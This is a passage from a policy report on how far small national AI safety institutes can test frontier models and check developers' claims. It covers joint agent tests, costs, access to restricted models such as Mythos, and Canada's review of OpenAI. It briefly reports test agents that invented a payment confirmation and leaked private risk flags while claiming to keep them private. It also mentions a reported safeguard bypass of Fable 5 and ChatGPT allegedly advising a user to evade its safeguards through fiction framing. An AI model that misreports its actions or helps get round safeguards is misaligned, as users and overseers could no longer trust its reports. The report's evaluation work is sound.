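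Singapore and Korea still got different results on Singapore's six tasks. The best agent did everything correctly and safely in 35 of 60 runs (58%) on Singapore's system and 21 of 60 (35%) on Korea's. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred, so the two systems probably measured slightly different things.

If a company reported 58% and an institute got 35%, the institute would have to rule out a difference in set-up before accusing the company of misreporting. But the safety ranking was more stable than the exact scores, since both institutes found that the same agent handled data most safely overall.

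The logs also showed faults that would not have been visible in the final answers. An agent booking a flight claimed to see a payment confirmation that had never appeared, then put two flights in the user's calendar. Another told a customer about the internal risk flags on the customer's account, then reported that it had kept them private. People reviewed a 10% sample of the logs to check the AI grader and look for unusual behaviour like this.

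### Skill with public models

Anyone could download the models in the first two exercises and in the hacking tests. Seah and colleagues do not name their closed-weight agent, and neither do Baek and colleagues, who reached theirs through ordinary online interfaces. None of the reports mentions an unreleased model or compares the results with a developer's confidential tests.

The exercises therefore show that the institutes have skill in testing, but to check a confidential claim, an institute would also need the developer's test conditions, the right version of the model, and enough confidence in its own methods to contradict the company. The institutes did not claim that the exercises showed more than skill in testing, since the exercises were mainly meant to improve methods. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* similarly describes a network that has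 refocused on the science of evaluation.

Adan and colleagues add that an independent evaluator must be able to repeat its tests and keep testing as new models come out. A joint exercise with a fixed end date doesn't show that an institute can do this.

### Each institute's own work

The table uses Adan and colleagues' record of who ran models, with each institute's other contributions.

| Institute | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 | Other tests and tools |
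|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Ran the main tests | Ran the fraud and leak tests | Moonshot; joint test with Korea |
| Korea | No runs recorded | Varied temperature and model size | Agent tests built on Inspect |
| Japan | Repeated the Japanese tests | No runs recorded | Open-source testing tool; guides |
| Australia | Repeated the Mandarin tests | Ran hacking tests | Extra measures for grading agents |
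| France | No runs recorded; supplied a hacking benchmark | Ran its own version on another model | New instructions for AI graders |
| EU AI Office | No runs recorded | Ran hacking tests | Analysis of hacking logs |
| Canada | No runs recorded | No runs recorded | Cantonese and Farsi analyses |
| Kenya | No runs recorded | No runs recorded; wrote ten fraud tasks | Kiswahili analysis |

An institute with a blank record may still have been able to run a test. Canada may have chosen to work on languages because other institutes were already handling the testing, though Adan and colleagues say this cannot be determined from the documents. Canada's institute had nine authors on the agent report, more than Korea's seven, so it had people to take part. But after two exercises without a recorded run, Canada has less public evidence of testing skill than Korea or Australia.

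A country can test models without an institute. Australia had not yet set one up when it repeated the Mandarin tests using researchers at Data61, part of the national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

Kenya's ten tasks covered phishing, impersonation and other fraud. Singapore ran them and supplied the grading method. The AI graders did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenya's testers were among those best placed to notice the errors, but they did not control the grading tools.

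Singapore has also used volunteers. In late 2024, more than 350 people from nine countries looked for biased stereotypes in four language models, in English and regional languages, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute. Volunteers can inexpensively find problems that a small staff would miss, but this approach would not work for secret models or dangerous knowledge. In July 2026 the institute published advice on testing complete AI systems as well as the models inside them, which is useful for a hospital or bank that adds its own data and tools to a model.

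The Japan AI Safety Institute's main product is an open-source tool that turns the institute's written guides into tests a company can run. The institute released the tool in September 2025 and then asked about ten companies what to improve. The institute has also published a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems and is leading work on a shared set of safety benchmarks. Most of this work helps Japanese companies test their own products and does little to check what OpenAI or Anthropic says about a new model.

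### The Cabinet Office's criticism of Japan's institute

In April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office found that the country's AI safety institute could not build tools or run evaluations without partners and contractors. It contrasted the institute with foreign ones that have dedicated test facilities and computing power and examine frontier models before release.

The Cabinet Office also found that the institute did not look for backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer people's opinions. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as a phrase, that makes a model behave differently. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find one. If one phrase in a million triggers the backdoor, a tester who tries 10,000 phrases at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Searching more effectively requires white-box access and researchers with rare skills. The US centre already works on backdoors as part of its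 assessments of foreign systems.

The institute's record seems to contradict part of this criticism. It repeated the Japanese tests in February 2025 and says it developed the testing tool it released that September. But that tool sounds very much like the one the Cabinet Office credits to NEC and other contractors. Repeating a prepared set of prompts on an open-weight model is also a much smaller job than designing a new test for a frontier model, so an institute can do the first and still deserve the criticism.

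Japan's Cabinet Office had a reason to stress the institute's weaknesses, since it was arguing for more people and money. But it also helps oversee the institute and had little to gain from embarrassing it. The criticism is probably fair for Japan, but it does not apply to every institute of that size. Korea also planned for about 30 people, and its institute built its own agent tests. Japan's institute has spent much of its effort on guides, standards and working groups with companies.

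### What makes testing cheaper

Open software such as Inspect saves the most work at the start. It runs the tasks, connects the model to its tools and keeps the logs, so a small team can spend its time on the tasks themselves. In the hacking tests, Britain suggested code that put both models' messages and tool calls into a standard Inspect format. Those tests also used the US centre's published version of one benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute has since released an engineering playbook, which could help other institutes avoid some of the mistakes it made while building its own systems.

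Benchmarks are free to copy too, but they need adapting. Singapore had to turn some chatbot questions into tasks for agents and write new tools for those tasks. Models may have trained on public tasks, so these are more useful for checking a testing system than for checking a developer's claims.

AI models can do much of the repetitive work. In the test by Singapore and Korea, one model played the human user and graded the agents. The institutes improved the grading by replacing vague questions with factual ones. For example, they asked whether an email contained an API key, a kind of password for software, rather than whether it disclosed sensitive information. Each task had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria. A person needs some time to write them, but the model can then apply them to hundreds of runs.

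Joint exercises can also show where to save money. The hacking tests allowed each attempt up to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the most it could cost to test one model is:

- 119 tasks × 10 attempts × 2.5 million tokens = about 3 billion tokens, or $15,000

Seah and colleagues found that results improved little beyond 1 million tokens per attempt, and that the uncertainty stopped falling after about five attempts. With those limits, the cost falls by four-fifths:

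- 119 tasks × 5 attempts × 1 million tokens = 595 million tokens, or about $3,000

The saving may be smaller today, because stronger agents can make good use of more tokens on long tasks. But even at ten times the price, the computing would cost less than a tester's annual salary.

Human grading is the larger expense. The fraud and leak tests produced 312 logs per language, 156 from each agent. At ten minutes per log, one person would need 52 hours, or about seven working days, to grade one language, and 468 hours to grade all nine. The grading models of 2025 made too many mistakes to replace human graders. Newer ones are probably better, but an institute would still have to check a sample by hand in every language and for every new type of task.

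### What stays expensive

Someone still has to know whether a test measures a real danger. In the hacking tests, the institutes read logs to find out whether an agent had failed because it lacked skill or because a file was missing from the virtual machine. A general software engineer can find the missing file, but it takes a security specialist to judge whether an agent that solves competition puzzles could also break into a power company.

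Biology is harder still, and none of the joint exercises covered it. A virologist has to judge whether a model's instructions would work and which missing step would stop a beginner. Even the questions may be too dangerous to share with contractors or volunteers. An AI grader can compare an answer with a specialist's marking scheme, but an institute without a specialist can't reliably check the scheme. One specialist is barely enough, because they may know viruses well but bacteria poorly, and nobody else on the staff can check their work.

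Secure facilities have a high fixed cost. An institute with five testers needs locked rooms, separate computers and vetted staff just as an institute with 50 does, so security costs it far more per tester. It can borrow some of these from a defence or cybersecurity agency, but then has to fit in with the host's rules and priorities.

The main computing cost is running large open-weight models. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 1,000 gigabytes, which requires at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting 16 such chips at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost about $35,000 a month. An institute with a budget of several million dollars can afford that for a few months a year. But it could not put a developer's secret weights on an ordinary rented server, and training a model further takes more chips than running it.

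### Thirty people and eight releases

Suppose an institute has 30 staff, and ten of them can test models, roughly the share suggested by Japan's team structure in March 2026. Guides, meetings, training and leave take up 40% of their time, which leaves the equivalent of six full-time testers. From September to November 2026 they have 13 weeks:

- 6 testers × 13 weeks = 78 person-weeks

Developers release eight frontier models in that period, and the government worries about five risks: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, agents that ignore instructions, weak safeguards, and harm in the local language. That makes 40 combinations of model and risk. A light check of each takes half a person-week, and a full test that could contradict the developer takes four person-weeks. All these figures are assumptions, since the institutes do not publish how much work an evaluation takes.

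The light checks use 20 person-weeks. The remaining 58 are enough for 14 full tests.

| Institute | Person-weeks available | Full tests possible, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 staff, 10 testers | 78 | 14 |
| 30 staff, with AI tools halving the work of a full test | 78 | 29 |
| 60 staff, 20 testers | 156 | 34 |
| 100 staff, 33 testers | 257 | 40 |

On these numbers, making each test faster helps almost as much as doubling the staff. But the table assumes that any tester can work on any risk. If each tester knows only one of the five risks, every risk gets 15.6 person-weeks, and the light checks use four of them. That leaves enough for full tests of two models per risk, or ten tests in total. If the institute cannot hire a biologist, it can do no full tests on biology, however much time it has.

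The institute would do better to cover fewer risks. If it put all six testers on three risks, each risk would get 26 person-weeks, enough to test five of the eight models fully. The government would then need a partner for the other two risks, presumably including biology, and would have to accept that the institute tests some models only lightly.

So a few dozen people can check some claims by most developers, or most claims by one or two, but not every claim about every new model. This estimate depends most on the assumption that a full test takes four person-weeks. If testing strong agents on long tasks takes eight, the 14 full tests in the table's first row become seven. The release schedule also matters, because three models released in the same week would all need testing by the hacking specialists at once, even if those specialists had little to do for the rest of the month.

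### A test that would settle the question

The network could test this directly by having the UK institute prepare ten disclosures about models it has already examined. Five of the disclosures would contain a claim the institute knows to be wrong. For example, the developer might have left the filters on, allowed too few attempts, or used tasks that do not measure the danger. An institute with ten testers would get two months and the model access needed to check each disclosure. It would have to commit to its verdicts before seeing the UK institute's.

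If the small institute found at least four of the five false claims and wrongly rejected no more than one of the five true ones, that would be strong evidence that a team of its size can do the job. Someone guessing by coin toss would do that well only about 3.5% of the time:

- Chance of finding at least four of five false claims: 6/32
- Chance of wrongly rejecting at most one of five true claims: 6/32
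- Chance of both: (6/32)² = about 3.5%

If the institute caught the wrong settings but missed the badly chosen tasks, it would need specialist help, and sharing the work would seem more sensible than building a full team. If it did no better than guessing, its government would be relying on the word of the developer or a partner, regardless of what its own testers reported.

A real case would be even more convincing than a planned trial. A small institute would have to use its own tests to contradict a developer's claim about a frontier model, and another institute or the developer would have to confirm the finding. The joint exercises contain no such case.

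## Can a small institute count on access to the newest models?

An institute needs access to a new model before it can contradict the developer's claims about it. The events of 2026 mostly support the view that access depends on what the developer wants and what its home government permits, so hiring better testers would make little difference. Supporters of full testing teams disagree and expect institutes with skilled testers to be given access.

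### The restricted release of Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it gave only about 50 organisations access. The model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" and write the code to exploit them, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic's last public model had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software.

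Nearly all the first partners were American. Only the US and British governments had access before June, according to *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), a summary by the Australian MP Kate Chaney. In late April, the Korean lawmaker Lee Haemin complained that Britain had got the model through its AI institute while Korea had been left out (The Asia Business Daily, *Actively Seeking Participation in "Project Glasswing"*).

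Other countries had to rely on what the UK published. Campus Cyber (2026), a French cybersecurity hub, cited the UK institute's evaluation in its note on Mythos. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament on 5 May that "without direct access, we cannot test the model ourselves". It was using published evaluations, threat intelligence and conversations with AI companies to judge the risk. It added that it did not assume it would always get early access to every frontier model.

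Korea and Japan negotiated for access. Kim Myung-joo, the head of Korea's AI safety institute, joined officials from the science ministry and the intelligence service at a meeting with Anthropic on 11 May. The ministry asked to join Project Glasswing, the company's programme for Mythos partners. Digital Today named two obstacles, White House opposition to expanding the programme and the lack of a memorandum between Korea and Anthropic. Korea had access by 3 June but signed its memorandum only on 18 June, according to OraCore's *South Korea and Anthropic deepen AI safety ties*. The missing memorandum was evidently a minor obstacle, which suggests that the White House's position mattered more.

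US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Japanese Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama on 12 May that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would get Mythos within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*. Access took three weeks. The US Treasury would not normally tell another country's finance minister when a private company planned to share its product.

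On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they all had software on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. This risk is a sensible basis for choosing whom to protect, but it is unrelated to skill in testing models. Asia Insurance Post reported that a few public and private organisations in India also got the model, even though India is not a member of the international network.

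The government bodies that received Mythos were mostly cybersecurity agencies. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security received it, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*, as did the Korea Internet & Security Agency. Information Age reported that the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, welcomed the Australian government's inclusion. Japan planned to use the model in a government cyber-defence package, according to PulseAugur's *Japan's government gains access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would also receive it.

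### The June order

On 12 June, ten days after the expansion, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026), the company said it could not reliably block only foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

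Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the reasons for the directive. The company believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models could do the same. Before the launch, the US government, the UK institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

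The government apparently considered the weakness serious and Anthropic considered it minor, a dispute that an independent tester could have helped settle. But once Anthropic switched the models off, an institute in Tokyo or Seoul could not check either claim, even as an ordinary customer.

The order may also have affected a model it did not name. The Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* reported on 14 June that the order had halted Korea's participation, although Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview rather than Mythos 5. Anthropic said its other models would remain available, and Korea's science ministry was still trying to establish the facts. If the newspaper was right, Korea lost its place less than two weeks after announcing it.

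The US government relaxed the order on 26 June, but only for selected American organisations. A Commerce Department letter let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). More than 100 companies and institutions would get the model, according to a source cited in Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

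OpenAI also limited a release at the government's request, announcing the same day that only a small group of vetted partners, all in the United States, would get GPT-5.6 at first. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The company then scheduled the public release for Thursday 9 July, as AFP's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026) reported, so foreign customers waited about two weeks.

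It was still unclear who was making these decisions. In June, President Trump had signed an executive order promising a "voluntary process" for companies to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. OpenAI executives said no such process existed yet, according to the University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, citing CNBC, later reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval to add partners to their restricted programmes. A US official said decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*. Both accounts may be partly true, since companies may be free to refuse a request but, after 12 June, had a good idea of the possible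 consequences.

France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, described the June cut-off as the "kill switch" that people had been warning about. Singapore reacted more calmly. Its digital ministry, MDDI, told parliament on 7 July that export controls and geopolitics would continue to affect access, and that it would use several providers. Using several providers is a good plan for a government that needs a working model, but it does much less for a safety institute, because testing OpenAI's model can't show whether Anthropic's claims about its own model are true.

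### Britain loses early access and gets it back

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The company had not submitted it to the UK institute first. Citing a Financial Times story, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before releasing a model.

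Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more American and foreign partners access as quickly as possible. Britain's Cabinet Office said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies, including Anthropic. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that people in the government and the institute were privately worried.

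That same week, the UK institute tested OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI rates as having a "critical" level of hacking ability. So British testers could still get access to a powerful hacking model in early September. The US government may have already finished with Astra, or the two developers may have made different choices.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this was US policy for every new frontier model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request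 to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days before the Politico report.

A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, and the UK institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model. According to Stan, neither company would discuss the request with reporters. The White House did not answer questions from either news organisation.

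The Trump administration soon reversed the request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, announced that the UK institute would keep its early access. He said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

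As of mid-October, then, Britain's early access again rested on the consent of Washington and the companies.

### The record for six countries

Public sources describe some access to restricted models and many plans in smaller countries, but no clear case of an AI safety institute there testing a frontier model before release.

| Country | Restricted model given to a government body | Early access for the AI safety institute | Announced plans |
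|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Mythos, for cyber defence (June 2026) | Possible, but unclear | Testing frontier models for hacking ability |
| Korea | Mythos, to the Korea Internet & Security Agency (June 2026) | None documented | Evaluations with Anthropic |
| Canada | Mythos, to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (June 2026) | None documented | Possible coordinated evaluations with Britain |
| Singapore | None as of 5 May 2026 | No priority access to Anthropic's models | Technical exchanges with Anthropic; a white paper on access with Microsoft |
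| France | None documented | None documented | Wider EU talks on early access to cyber models |
| Australia | Mythos, for government bodies (announced June 2026) | None documented | Joint evaluations with Anthropic |

Smaller institutes may have early-access arrangements even though none is documented, because institutes and developers can keep them confidential. But an institute that had tested a new model early would have some reason to mention it, if only to attract staff.

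Japan is the hardest to classify. When Anthropic described its memorandum with Australia, it said the arrangement mirrored those with institutes in the US, the UK and Japan, "where early access and technical information sharing has helped governments". Taken literally, this means Japan's institute has had early access. But the sentence covers three institutes, and Japan's may have received only technical information. When Anthropic announced its agreement with the Japanese institute in October 2025, it mentioned work on evaluation methods and new trends, but its example of institutes testing a model was a joint US and UK evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office still listed the testing of partners' new products as future work, so any early access was probably limited.

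Japan's plans are more ambitious. Its draft AI plan called for tests of frontier models' hacking abilities and named the institute, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. But the institute probably couldn't test a restricted model unless the agencies that have it gave its testers access. The same is true in Korea and Canada. Anthropic may not have allowed such sharing, but asking would take little effort.

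In the Assemblée nationale's *Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique*, French MP Patricia Lemoine asked the government what guarantees France had over Mythos. ENISA's place in Glasswing is not such a guarantee, since an EU agency would have the model but France's own institute, INESIA, might not. ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* notes that INESIA's scope is not comparable to that of the UK institute, and that the EU has preferred to place legal duties on developers rather than build its own team of attackers.

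### Does the British case apply to smaller institutes?

The UK institute's access to new models changed several times between April and October 2026, though its skills hardly changed. It had access to Mythos Preview, helped test Fable 5 and tested Astra. It then did not get Mythos 5.1 and faced a hold on other new models before getting its access back. Decisions in Washington and at Anthropic, rather than the institute's skills, can explain these changes.

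Technical skill may help an institute get early access. Britain had Mythos Preview about two months before Canada and Australia. All three belong to the Five Eyes, so alliance membership can't explain Britain's earlier access. The UK institute's larger and more experienced team is an obvious possible explanation, and its early start and existing contacts with Anthropic may also have helped.

Singapore is the best evidence that skill alone doesn't bring access. It has the strongest public testing record among the small institutes, having run the main tests in two international exercises, but Koh reported that it still had no priority access in October. Skill may help only institutes with Britain's resources, or only those whose governments Washington already trusts with American models, and in either case a team of 30 can't count on skill to get access.

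A small institute needs consent from the developer and, at least for now, the US government to get early access to a new model. Suppose each would agree half the time, independently of the other. The institute would get early access to 25% of new models (0.5 × 0.5). If better testers raised the developer's rate to 90%, the institute would get 45%. Even a perfect team could not get more than 50%, because better testers would not make the US government more likely to agree.

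The White House may have wanted only for Americans to test first, not to exclude allies for good. The official's explanation and the quick reversal both support this reading. But a delay of a few weeks can use up all the time before a release. Britain also got the request reversed with the help of a minister's lobbying and, according to Narayan, a summit hosted by King Charles that brought ministers and technology executives together. Canada and Japan have good contacts in Washington too, as Bessent's message to Katayama showed, but they would be asking for access their institutes have never clearly had.

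A developer may deny a small institute access without any involvement from the US government. Microsoft agreed to early testing by the American and British institutes in spring 2026 but did not promise it to Australia or Singapore, and there is no sign that Washington told it to hold back. *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI*, a commentary in the Australian publication The Strategist, argued that governments may have to negotiate access with one another and cannot take even that for granted. I think even a deal with Washington is not enough if the developer sees no benefit in another tester.

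Losing early access matters less when a model soon goes on sale. If a full test takes four person-weeks, as assumed above for a 30-person institute, two testers need two weeks. With a week of early access, they could report one week after the launch instead of two. The extra week is a tolerable delay for advice to hospitals or banks, but testers using the public version usually can't switch off its filters, and the developer can't fix what they find before customers get the model.

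Lack of access is a much bigger problem when a model never goes on general sale. Japan and Korea waited eight weeks for Mythos Preview, from 7 April to the start of June, and then gave it to people defending computer systems. Their AI safety institutes may never have used it. Restricted models are also the ones governments most need checked for dangers.

### Ways around the restrictions

Developers kept signing agreements with smaller countries after the restrictions began. Anthropic signed one with Korea six days after the June order, and one with Singapore two days after Britain announced that its own access was safe. But neither agreement publicly promises early access to models, and a company and a government can sign a cooperation agreement without having the permission needed for that access.

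Young and Yeo (2026) reported in *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore* that Anthropic also wants to host its frontier models in the country. Local hosting might help Singapore keep sensitive data at home, but it would have made no difference under the June order, which applied to foreign nationals wherever they were.

Anthropic's plan for Glasswing is more promising. The company said in June that it would prioritize safety testers, infrastructure providers and maintainers of important open-source software in later expansions. An institute with a few good testers could apply as a safety tester, but it would still have to meet Anthropic's security requirements and perhaps get US government approval.

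Open-weight models are easier to get, and the US government's planned security review covered only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Once an institute has a copy, no developer or government can switch it off. Singapore's digital ministry said in May that open models would probably match Mythos' hacking abilities within months. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

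If they are right, a small institute could study these abilities fairly soon without anyone's permission. But it would get the model on the same day as criminals, so its tests would give the government no advance warning. It also could not use an open model to check Anthropic's claims about Mythos' safeguards, because those filters and controls are part of Anthropic's service. An open model is probably most useful for practice. Testers can write a hacking test, debug it, and have it ready when a closed model goes on sale.

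A domestic developer, such as Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada, might be more willing to give its own government access to its models, and a US order would not stop it from doing so. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*, Mensch told a French parliamentary inquiry that his company's models could find the same flaws as Mythos, and warned the army against letting Mythos scan its code. Mensch sells a competing product, so France would be wise to test his claim about Mistral's models before relying on it.

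INESIA could check Mistral's own test results if the company gave it both the results and the model. This would be excellent practice in checking a developer, including with methods that require access to a model's inner workings. Canada could ask the same of Cohere, though the published plans with that company are mainly about using AI in government. A government that promotes a national company may also be reluctant to publish a bad result about it. Most French and Canadian users of Claude or ChatGPT would still depend on American companies' claims, so access to a domestic model is useful but doesn't replace access to American ones.

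### Evidence that would settle the question

System cards often name the outside groups that tested a model before release. For the next ten frontier models, governments could record which institutes got access to each one, how early, and with which safeguards removed. This would also show whether Britain's access has returned.

Japan is a good test case because its institute is supposed to reach 60 people by March 2027. If developers start giving it new models as its testing team grows, while Korea and Singapore still get none, that would be good evidence that an institute's skill helps it get access. If all three institutes gain access in the same month after talks with Washington, US permission is the better explanation. If Washington gives general consent and access doesn't change, the developers are the obstacle.

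Governments could test this without waiting for ten releases. Japan, Canada and Singapore could each ask the same developer for the same unreleased model, on the terms the UK institute gets, and publish the reply. They would learn more from a refusal that gave a reason than from another memorandum.

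## Can it obtain confidential material and act on it? Canada and OpenAI

Some of a developer's most important safety claims concern its own rules and records. An institute has to ask for the files to check those claims, because early access to a model does not help. Canada made the best-documented request of this kind after a former ChatGPT user carried out a mass shooting. OpenAI gave ministers a list of promises within days. But nine months after the government asked its AI safety institute for a review, there is no public sign that the institute has finished it.

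### The shooting and the summons

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. Human reviewers looked at the conversations, and the company banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. After The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had known about the disturbing conversations, AI minister Evan Solomon summoned the company's safety team to Ottawa and found its protocols lacking, according to The Logic's *OpenAI commits stronger safety protocols*.

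O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Solomon on 26 February, two days after that meeting. She wrote that the reviewers had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required before it went to the police. OpenAI had since relaxed the rule so that it could report a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that the company would have reported the account under the new rule. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which the company discovered only after Van Rootselaar's name became public.

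O'Leary promised to keep improving the rule with the Canadian government and outside experts, and to set up a direct contact for Canadian police. OpenAI would also point users in distress to local services and get better at catching banned users who return. She did not mention Canada's AI safety institute or offer the government any documents.

Solomon then spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in March. Altman agreed that the company would review cases it had already flagged and report any that met the new standard to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. This promise is useful, but OpenAI does the reviewing, so the police see only the cases it sends them. Its mistake in June 2025 was not sending one. To find similar mistakes, someone outside the company would have to look at the accounts OpenAI flagged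 but did not report.

That could have been a job for the institute. After the March meeting, the government said Solomon would ask the institute to examine the company's model and give his office technical advice.

### Two accounts of the institute's access

On 10 April, at the Liberal Party's convention in Montreal, Solomon said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report. He promised, "We will get accountability" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*).

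Four days later he was more cautious, telling senators that he had made five requests of OpenAI, including that it "open up the door" to the institute so that the institute could make a good assessment. He said the institute was looking closely at the company's systems and that he would respond once it reported back to him with its assessment (Senate of Canada, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026, session transcript).

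By 30 April the institute's access was no longer complete. Solomon said the process wasn't finished and the institute was "working now on the parameters of exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*. He indicated that the talks covered sensitive information about algorithms. Asked how far along they were, he said they were "probably a little beyond negotiating the info".

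Solomon probably overstated the institute's access on 10 April, perhaps because OpenAI had agreed to it in principle. On 30 April he was talking about what the institute was going to get, and he said the government did not understand "what's in the black box of their enforcement threshold". The threshold is the point at which a worrying conversation is reported to the police, so anyone given the protocols should have looked for it first. Both statements could still be true if OpenAI had handed over its written rules by 10 April but was still negotiating over how its detection software works.

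The dispute over algorithms is also a little odd, because OpenAI's software did flag the account and people then decided not to report it. Marc Miller, the culture minister, called it "fundamentally a human error". To examine that decision, the institute mainly needed the reviewers' instructions and case notes. It would need information about the software to find out why OpenAI missed the second account, or how many dangerous users the software never flags. The institute could have asked for those documents first and argued about the algorithms later, and it may have done so.

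### What followed

The government changed its policy without publishing anything from the institute. In late April it had not decided whether its planned online harms bill would cover chatbots. On 10 June it introduced Bill C-34, which covers them (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). The bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly, which includes reducing the risk of harmful content and having a plan for conversations about suicide or violence. It would also create a digital safety regulator, which is expected to take 18 months to set up (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted.

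Solomon had said in April that the government must "first see what's in there before we can regulate". Either he had seen enough of OpenAI's material by June, or the government went ahead with the bill before he had. The institute may have advised on the bill privately, but there is no public evidence that it did.

The national AI strategy of 4 June promised the institute another C$50 million, as much as it had received for its first five years, partly for "transparency evaluations" of AI models. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Securing Canada's Global AI Advantage* (2026), a briefing written for Solomon four days later, lists this funding but does not mention the OpenAI review. *Canada's AI strategy promises to protect citizens* (McLauchlan, 2026) cites experts who noted that the strategy proposed no new rules for how companies use AI and only repeated the promise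 of privacy and online safety laws. More funding will help the institute read the material it receives, but does not require companies to send any.

In September the American magazine Mother Jones published details of the conversations. ChatGPT had allegedly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and told Van Rootselaar that she could get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. Solomon's office said he had not known about these specific conversations (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT interactions*).

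This is the most informative evidence about the review, but it does not prove that the institute failed. Solomon had asked to see OpenAI's protocols, and the institute may never have requested the conversations, which were also evidence in a police investigation. But it would be hard to judge whether the reviewers had applied their rule sensibly without reading the same conversations. If the institute did see them, it apparently did not tell the minister what they contained.

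Prime Minister Mark Carney said on 29 September that Parliament would deal with AI safety that autumn. Bill C-34 was still not law, and it was unclear whether he meant that bill or a new one, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026). Sharma also wanted changes to the Criminal Code. Robert Diab, a law professor, thought the existing offences and the bill would be enough.

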